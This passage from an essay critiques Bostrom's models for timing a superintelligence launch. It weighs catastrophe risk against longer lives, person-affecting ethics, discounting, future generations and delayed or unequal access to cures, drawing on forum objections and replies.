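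In the comments on Bostrom's forum post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit also objected that the analysis left no room for the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient may make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it deserves some weight alongside other moral views, so it is worth finding out what follows from it. He thinks the effect of people's wish to see their children do well roughly cancels out, because grandparents who love their grandchildren have a reason to prefer a later launch, and grandchildren who love their grandparents have a reason to prefer an earlier one.

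Häggström suspects that this kind of answer lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then describe it as mere calculation when anyone objects. Bostrom states his assumptions clearly near the start of the paper. But he also writes, without qualification, that the appropriate comparison is surgery and not Russian roulette, and a reader who remembers only that sentence will miss the most important assumption.

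Häggström is less fair about the numbers. He reports that immediate launch is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk, but this is true only if safety research achieves nothing and people value all years equally. If safety research still achieves nothing but people discount future years at 3%, the best choice is never to launch.

Another forum critic attacked the 97% figure by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second monstrous, yet the first seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

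Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% as an acceptable risk. It is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and his later models include some of the factors it omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. This moral distinction is reasonable, but it does not come from the model, which covers only how long and how well people live. The critic's point also applies to the later models, with a lower risk in place of 97%.

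### Future generations

If the risk that humanity wouldn't survive a launch is 50% today, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the timing model's best launch date is about nine years away. The risk would still be 32%, and people now alive could expect to live about 774 more years on average. Waiting 76 years would reduce the risk to 1%, but most of them would be dead by then, and their average would be only about 240 years. The early launch is much better for them, but it lowers humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 99% to 68%.

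Even very slight concern for later people changes the result. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of everyone who might come after them, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would halve to about 16%.

One commenter on the forum said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and might have left no descendants. Bostrom answered that governments, too, mostly serve the people now alive, and spend far more on them than on long-term problems like nuclear waste. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. That seems right, and the difference matters because, as the calculation above shows, people can prefer a much later date even if they care less about their descendants than about themselves.

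Philosophers also argue about whether the person-affecting view is coherent. The usual objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. A choice made now can change who is later born, so someone who has a barely good life because of it may have no complaint, since they would not otherwise have existed. Simple person-affecting views therefore permit creating that person instead of a different one with a wonderful life. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* notes that a growing number of philosophers accept this result and that others have built wider versions of the view that avoid it, and presents a new dilemma for both. An adviser who doubts the view might therefore give it some weight in a decision about superintelligence, but would not let it settle the matter alone.

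### If the cure is slow or does not reach everyone

In the models, everyone's risk of death drops on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because treatments must go through trials and then reach people all over the world. A superintelligence would face some of the same delays, however good its designs were.

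How much a late or uncertain cure matters depends on how people value distant years. If all years count equally, it matters little. If the cure arrived 20 years after the launch, about four in ten people now alive would die before it came, on Bostrom's assumed death rate, but the threshold in the simple model would fall only from 97% to 95%. If the cure had only a one-in-ten chance of ever arriving, the threshold would still be 77%. But with 3% discounting, a 20-year delay cuts the threshold from 44% to about 21%, because the extra centuries begin later while the risk of catastrophe comes at once.

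Death is the worst outcome in Bostrom's models, but several commenters pointed out that some outcomes could be worse, such as a few people using the technology to enslave the rest. If a failed launch were as bad for people as 1,400 extra years are good, the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Other commenters doubted that everyone would receive the cure. If only one person in ten did, the average life expectancy would be the same as with a one-in-ten chance of a cure for all, so the model would again give a threshold of 77%. But the other nine would run the same risk of being killed and gain no extra years, so their acceptable risk would be zero unless superintelligence improved their lives in some other way.
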